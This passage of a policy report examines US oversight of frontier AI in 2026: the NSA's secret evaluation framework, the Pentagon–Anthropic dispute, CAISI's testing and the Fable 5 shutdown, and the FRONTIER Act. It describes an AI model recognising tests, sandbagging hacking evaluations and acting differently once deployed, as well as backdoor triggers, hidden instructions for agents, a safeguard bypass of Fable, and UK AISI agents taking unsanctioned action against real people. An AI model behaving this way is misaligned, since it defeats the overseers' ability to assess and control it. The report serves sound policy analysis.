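The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline, but did not publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. An official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials went through the draft on August 4 with companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

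Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them. Several offices would send officials to take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

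The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This makes the scheme easier to run, but nobody can withdraw an open model if a danger appears later. Because the framework asks for nearly finished models, officials test something close to what people will use. It also leaves companies to watch earlier versions by themselves, and the July incidents began in companies' own tests.

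In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption and political manipulation of AI (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

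### Testing as a customer

A defense agency in charge of frontier AI would have good reasons to fund tests of dangerous capabilities, because it has networks to defend and enemies who will use the same models. The framework's phrase "national security risks" is broader than the June order's focus on hacking and could also cover help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The Defense Department also tests models before using them. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit, cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model that Anthropic supplies for military systems. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise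 the tests, so the department does not have to rely on the developer's claims about how a model performs.

These tests mostly show whether a model is useful to the people who ordered it, which doesn't establish that it is safe. In 2025 the CDC used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result, but government lawyers still brought up the episode repeatedly in the lawsuit. An agency with a job to finish will usually count refusals as faults, while a tester concerned with public safety might count some of them as safeguards that worked. An owner that both uses and evaluates models would be under pressure to treat refusals as faults for everyone.

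### Who could check a result?

To reproduce an evaluation, a researcher needs the test material, the scoring rules and the same version of the model with the same tools. Classified benchmarking makes most of these unavailable.

| Group | Could read a result? | Could repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and the other reviewing offices | Yes | Yes |
| The model's developer | If officials think it appropriate | Only if officials also share the test material |
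| Outside researchers | If officials think it appropriate | Only with clearance and access to the model |
| Congressional committees | Probably, in closed briefings | No |
| Other developers and the public | No | No |

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid. As Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, detailed tests of hacking ability could help criminals measure and improve their own systems. But officials could protect the test material and still publish how many models they tested and how many crossed the threshold, as auditors did with the overall results of airport security tests in 1999.

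Secrecy matters most when testers make mistakes, because outside researchers can spot those mistakes only if they know how the test worked. Testers can easily underestimate a model by giving it poor tools or too little time. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that the NSA's criteria will not go through the public comment that federal standards usually do. Developers may not know beforehand whether their models qualify.

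Iris Liu makes a related criticism in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA's director helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider checks the decision. Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But they depend on the department for contracts, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency in charge.

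A large collection of sensitive information about models would also attract spies and thieves, as the Congressional Research Service warns. The NSA has already lost some of its hacking tools.

### Alignment as a question of control

In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety was alignment with human values, and its example of security was protecting AI from cyberattacks. If a defense or intelligence agency took charge, its officials would probably continue that shift. They would ask whether the lawful user can control a model, whether an insider might misuse or alter it, and whether an enemy has tampered with it.

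An enemy might plant data that makes a model misbehave when it sees a particular phrase, or hide instructions in a document that an AI agent will read. A thief might steal the model's weights. Intelligence agencies have decades of experience with attacks like these. Officials would also still treat the most obvious form of loss of control, a model ignoring an order to stop, as their problem, because such a model would fail a test of controllability.

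Investigators who search for tampering assume that someone is to blame. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and this can happen without a spy or saboteur. Investigators who found no tampering might close the case while the fault remained in the model. Controllability also doesn't address what the lawful user wants, since a perfectly obedient model would help an official watch millions of citizens as readily as it would help repair a power grid.

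A model that behaves well only when tested is even harder to catch. It might recognize a test from artificial-looking files or a familiar type of task, follow every instruction, and pass the reliability tests, then act differently once it has real access. It might also fail a hacking test on purpose, and the NSA's director would then have no reason to designate it. To find such a model, testers would have to compare how it behaves when it seems to be watched and when it doesn't, study its internal workings, or monitor it closely in use.

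Only the government can do that monitoring on classified systems. Anthropic cannot see the prompts that military users give Claude. The government version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. If a model behaved differently after approval, its developer might never find out, even though the developer knows the most about how to fix the problem.

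Security agencies do have one habit that would help: they limit what each employee can access and keep monitoring them, because someone can pass a background check and betray the agency later. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens have had to monitor their own staff this way since 2012. Officials could treat a model the same way without first settling questions about its goals. In the June order, however, "insider-risk" refers only to protecting a company's model while the government has it.

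### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after an 18-month review. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

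In the fall of 2025 the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. His first argument was a technical judgment about a model's limits, the kind of information an evaluator should want.

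The department mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had told him that commanders would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Thayer (2026), writing for a policy group allied with the administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people relying on it. That concern is reasonable, because elected officials and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and commanders need tools that work when they give an order.

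On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger, or compel its services under the Defense Production Act, treating it as a necessity. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

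Hegseth relied on two laws, one from 2010 and another from 2018, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court in California | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the bans and the designation under the 2010 law |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) | Judges declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
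| August 27 | California | Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Judges upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms does not resemble sabotage. Government lawyers had dropped an early claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Their remaining argument was that the government did not trust the company. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael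 wrote it. The government said that reorganizations in 2025 had given the task to Michael's office.

The judges in Washington deferred much more to the department. In April they described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and weighed it against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a conflict (the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At a later hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Both voted to uphold the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

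Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, the department can exclude Claude under the 2018 law, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

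The dispute shows the risk of letting a customer act as overseer. Michael was trying to get Claude on the department's terms while also judging how dangerous its maker was, a conflict similar to the Atomic Energy Commission's. The department treated the unpredictability that troubled Katsas and Rao as a question of whether to trust one supplier. It is a real alignment problem, but every frontier model has it, so switching suppliers does not remove it. The dispute also gives other developers a new reason to keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about such risks.

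However, this dispute was over contract terms, not the result of an evaluation. The NSA also acted differently from Hegseth's office. According to news reports that Lin cited, the agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos in April, weeks after the Secretary of Defense had called the company a security risk. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an arrangement with Anthropic that places cleared AI specialists at the NSA to help test and secure commercial models. An NSA testing program might be more restrained than the Pentagon was, although the agency's director answers to the Secretary.

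### What this owner could offer

The NSA knows what foreign hackers can already do, so it can judge better than a civilian laboratory whether a model would give them something new. Defense and intelligence agencies also have isolated networks for testing a model that might try to escape its test environment. Trump's June memorandum orders more high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Defense Department's budget could easily cover a testing program. The Brennan Center reports that CISA has lost a third of its staff under Trump, while the NSA has largely avoided steep cuts. However, the NSA lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025.

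Defense or intelligence ownership could speed up some work and delay other work. The NSA reportedly started using Mythos within weeks of its announcement. But anyone new to classified work has to wait for a clearance, and Anthropic's took a year and a half. A small developer or a university team could miss several generations of models in that time.

A defense agency in charge of frontier AI would still need the companies that build it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Commerce officials had predicted that companies would stop cooperating with an intelligence agency.

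The large developers at the August briefing accepted the arrangement despite the NSA's central role, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). They may have felt they had little choice after the export controls in June and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. A company that cooperates out of fear may hand over a finished model without volunteering information about problems it noticed during training, which testers looking for alignment failures need.

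Commerce's other objection, that foreign governments would see the testing as a weapon, is more convincing. Ropes & Gray expects that foreign developers who submit models to an American spy agency could face security objections at home, which might push American and foreign AI further apart. The NSA's tests would also show it which models are best at breaking into foreign networks. Foreign experts already distrusted the NSA's encryption methods in 2018, even though they could examine them.

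## What would Commerce ownership change?

The Commerce Department already deals with frontier AI in two ways, through CAISI's voluntary tests and BIS's export controls. When BIS used those controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, the department's testers had little influence on the decision. If Commerce took charge of frontier AI, its evaluations would probably be technical and cooperative, and its officials would treat alignment as a property to measure and write standards for. Developers would not have to act on the results, and the White House could keep them from the public.

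### What the testing center measures

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It committed to the benchmarks in advance so that it could not pick them by their results. Two were not public, so DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained its model on them.

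CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. If they are equal, the chance is 50 percent. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

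Customers who relied on DeepSeek's own report would have overestimated its model. The report's figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated a lag of eight months. On a public software test, the model came within five percentage points of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

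CAISI also tests security and safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) tested another Chinese model in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers hid malicious instructions in this material and checked whether the model obeyed them. None of the publicly known attacks they tried worked. The model also refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building working attacks on software, in which testers didn't say the purpose was malicious.

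CAISI conducted the third study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers noted that this network was easier to attack than a real one because nobody was defending it and the designers had deliberately left a way in.

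### Who can stop the reports

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause would last while the government implemented Trump's June 2 order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That order makes the government's own cyber tests classified, so officials may have worried that CAISI would publish overlapping results.

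Senator Ted Budd objected on June 26. In *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and asked that CAISI be able to publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House and sent only a copy to Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

The halt did not stop all of the center's publications. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, that were published after the June instruction, although ABC News carried a report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists no assessments devoted to an American model in that period, but the reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison. The public can therefore read a 21-page official study of GLM-5.2 but no equivalent for the newest models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

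A standards laboratory normally publishes its methods, so outsiders can check them. For example, CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the model about 21 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while the joint report a week later gives it 24 percent. Anyone can see the difference, which may come from the test settings, and ask what caused it.

However, this openness depends on the officials who oversee the laboratory. Officials stopped the reports on American models with an instruction, without changing any law. UK AISI has continued to publish, even about its own mistakes. It disclosed that during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

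### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that the government acted after a 24-hour scramble.

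At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. It required a license to give any foreign person access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

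David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, defended the government's position, saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He argued that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Loveless (2026), an export lawyer, added in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

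Anthropic complied with the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that every developer's safeguards have similar narrow gaps, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

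Two weeks later, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that every other model it had tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and Rasser could not establish whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30. The next day, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable was available worldwide.

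Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own experts thought well of the safeguards that Commerce had treated as an emergency. NIST lists no report on those tests, so the public has only Anthropic's account of the researchers' conclusions.

The testers had little say in any case. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and that its director received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision to shut it down came from a struggle among people close to the President. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

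### Is a prompt an export?

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a German engineer in California, for example, is legally an export to Germany. The rule probably covers foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with a model's weights. It is much less clear whether the rule covers a customer who asks a question of a model on an American server, because the customer sees only the answer.

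Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

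Commerce could reply that using a model can amount to copying it. In distillation, a rival asks a model a vast number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that the deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code.

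Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government and finds the legal framework at least plausible. Some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. That theory fits the June letter poorly, because the letter restricted the models themselves and named no particular kind of answer. Rozenshtein also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which it would hardly have needed if existing law clearly covered that use.

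A court could settle this. Legion LegalTech, which built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026) and accused the government of exceeding the export control statute (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide, and there was no report of a ruling by early December. Commerce could therefore use the same power again while its legality remains uncertain, and a company with 90 minutes to respond will probably comply before it challenges the order.

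### Tests that nobody has to obey

Developers' cooperation gives CAISI access that ordinary users do not have. For the comparisons in its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which shows what a model could do if someone got past them. Outside researchers who test the public version may be measuring the effect of the safeguards as much as the model's abilities. CAISI did not need cooperation to test the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, because it could download their weights and run them on its own servers.

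But no developer or federal agency has to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their newest models credited Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Britain's institute cannot regulate either, so its better record must come from something else, such as its larger staff or closer ties to the rest of government.

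As owner, Commerce could give advice or force a shutdown, but it could do little in between. Rasser calls emergency export controls a blunt tool. A regulator might have ordered Anthropic to fix the filter within a week while Fable stayed available. Commerce instead cut off access for every foreigner because that was what its law allowed, though even that may not have been legal.

A developer might also hesitate to show problems to a center whose parent department can withdraw the developer's product the same evening. So far, though, Anthropic has responded by promising the government earlier access to its models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, staff to work alongside the testers and computing power for their research. It made those promises on the day the controls ended, so they are weak evidence of how a company would behave without that pressure.

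### Alignment as a measurement problem

Measurement is what NIST does best, and it suits some alignment questions much better than others.

| Question about a model | Can testers measure it? |
|---|---|
| Does it refuse harmful requests? | Yes, but the result depends on how they word the task |
| Does it stick to its user's task when a document contains hostile instructions? | Yes, by counting successful hijackings |
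| How serious is a way around its safeguards? | Partly; the industry had no agreed scale in June 2026 |
| Does it behave the same when it doesn't suspect a test? | Poorly; they can estimate how often it recognizes one |
| Does it hide aims from its developer? | Not with any of the tests in CAISI's three reports |

The lack of a scale for rating bypasses made the Fable dispute worse. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, officials could have asked in June whether weaker models could do the same thing. If so, the bypass would have scored low on the first measure, which would have been a reason to leave Fable online. A standards body is well suited to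 this work. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents.

The last two questions in the table are harder because a model can change its behavior while it is being tested. Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, put several Chinese models into fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and checked whether they treated the situations as safety tests. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report, gives Kimi K2.6, an earlier model from Kimi K3's developer, a score of 60 percent.

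Standardization could make this worse. Scientists want a test that anyone can repeat, but developers may train on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and their models may learn to recognize it. CAISI already keeps its hijacking test private for both American and Chinese models. An alignment program at Commerce would probably have to publish its methods and scores while keeping the test material private.

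Officials might also focus too much on what they can count. Refusals and hijackings can be reported as percentages, so officials could start treating those scores as a measure of alignment as a whole, even though a model with a hidden aim could score well on both. CAISI has had people who understand this problem, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's models. But the most useful evidence may come from tests designed to measure something other than alignment. Britain's institute discovered its misbehaving agents during a test of hacking ability, so testers who read test records closely may find alignment failures that they weren't measuring.

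### Promoting the industry it tests

Commerce and its testing center, CAISI, have the dual mandate that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission. Under its mission statement, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, CAISI is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. These duties give CAISI a reason to publish the weaknesses of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones, and its list of releases has followed that pattern since June.

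The reports look fairly honest. CAISI said GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it was released and that it resisted hijacking well. It also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. A center that wanted only to help American companies would have left those findings out. The choice of which models get a public report is stronger evidence of bias, and the White House influenced that choice.

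The duty to promote industry also did not stop Commerce from shutting down a leading American product. The department was harsher in June than most safety regulators would have been, then reversed itself within three weeks. The duty may still have influenced the reversal, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry, as Rozenshtein notes. Rozenshtein also wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. That suggests the administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have mattered more than any general policy toward the industry.

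Commerce ownership creates this conflict of interest, but it also gives the country a tester that companies are willing to work with. Budd called CAISI's experts "a trusted resource", and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. CAISI has earned some of that trust, because its staff are widely considered among the government's best on AI. But companies may also like CAISI because it cannot punish them, and if Commerce had real power over releases, it would probably lose some of their goodwill.

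### A bill to make the center permanent

CAISI has no statute of its own, so a Commerce Secretary could rename it, redirect it or close it. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish it in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, within NIST. The June 16 text would let the center test models under voluntary agreements, in classified or unclassified form. It would also entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. These powers might have given the testers more influence on the Fable decision.

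The bill would not prevent another halt to publication. The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary. Information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information requests, and the center could release it only with the companies' consent.

The text also bars any government from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This protects cooperation, because a developer could report a problem without fear that BIS would use the report to act against it. Read literally, though, if CAISI learned from a developer that a model was dangerous, the government might be unable to use that information to regulate the model. The bill gives the center no regulatory power and would expire after five years.

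The center's list of duties covers jailbreaks, stolen or altered models, and AI help with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. It does not include alignment or loss of control, although the director could study other risks and support standards for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If an AI system escaped its test environment, the center could act only if the director chose to treat the escape as a security problem.

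In the last week of June, the Science Committee took up the bill, which includes an optional study of moving the center within Commerce. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have privately considered moving it out of Commerce to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's role in promoting growth could conflict with ensuring safety. Energy has supercomputers and national security laboratories, Defense has more expertise in military use, and State has more in diplomacy. The bill's study would not have to consider any of these departments, and the decision to conduct it would belong to the Commerce Secretary, whose department would lose the center in such a move.

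## What would a regulator with legal powers change?

A regulator could require developers to disclose risks and accept outside checks, and could restrict a model over its developer's objections. No agency can do all of this now. The most detailed plan for a regulator is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would give the Commerce Department new powers over frontier developers. Developers would have to report some alignment failures, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, but developers would not need permission to release one.

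Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. In June they had released a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft gave CAISI a central role, but the introduced bill does not mention CAISI and relies on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

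### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) calculations. Developers' duties grow with their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has started training a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
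| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Also hire an assessor licensed by Commerce |

Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A computing threshold is easy to apply but can go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

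Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon in a way that public sources could not, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover most military uses.

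The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. The bill provides no money for this work apart from a fee that covers the cost of registration. Large developers would have to register and name their main owners before developing or operating a frontier model. The Under Secretary could not refuse a company that files an accurate form and pays the fee, so registration would not be a license. The fine for not registering would be $10,000 a day, a trivial amount for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI.

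### Two kinds of outside check

The annual auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, while the licensed assessor, which the bill calls an "independent verification organization", would judge whether the plan is good enough. The assessor would see unredacted records and report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the assessor would have another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

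The standard assessors must apply is loose. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability into account. On a simple reading, a model expected to bring $10 billion in benefits could pass with a 50 percent chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, because the expected loss is only $500 million. Regulations might tighten this, but a developer would still have a reason to predict large benefits.

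Private assessors also rely on income from the companies they judge. Khan made this criticism of OpenAI's June proposal for a federal framework, in which developers would also hire their own auditors. Khan suggests that government staff could do the assessments faster and more independently, because there are only about five frontier developers. A private assessor with so few possible clients would depend heavily on each one for income.

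The FRONTIER Act has some safeguards against this. Assessors would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and GAO would report every year on whether they are. An assessor could lose its license if a model it had checked turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill also shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organizations might take the job without that shield, but it means a careless assessor risks little more than its license.

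Developers may also learn to pass the tests. Applicants for a license must explain how they will keep their methods up to date, and the Under Secretary can order a new assessment to check earlier findings. Khan's more basic concern is that developers will help write the tests, because they employ most of the experts, so the industry would choose what is measured even under a strict law.

Hadfield (2026) makes a more hopeful case for this kind of system in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, arguing that law should create ways to make and apply rules. Examples include registers of frontier models and "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private organizations to do some of the regulating. Such a market needs several assessors and enough customers to keep them in business, and frontier AI does not yet have either.

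### How Commerce could stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply only to certain users, or let the model stay available as long as the developer added a particular safeguard.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the Secretary decides that there is no time.
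2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it after making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal.

Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to ten years in prison.

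This is a clear improvement on the letter that shut down Fable in June. The Secretary would have to describe the danger, say what would end the order, and notify Congress within three days. If, as Anthropic reported, weaker models could write the same exploit code, it would have been hard to show that Fable posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

But the process leaves the Secretary with a lot of power. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so the whole episode could have taken place under a single provisional order. The Secretary would also run the hearing and could ignore the Under Secretary's advice. Before making a final finding, the Secretary must apply any relevant testing methods the Secretary has published, so a Secretary who published none could skip that technical assessment.

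The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A President could still restrict a model for another reason, such as espionage. The developer could then sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### Other agencies that could do the job

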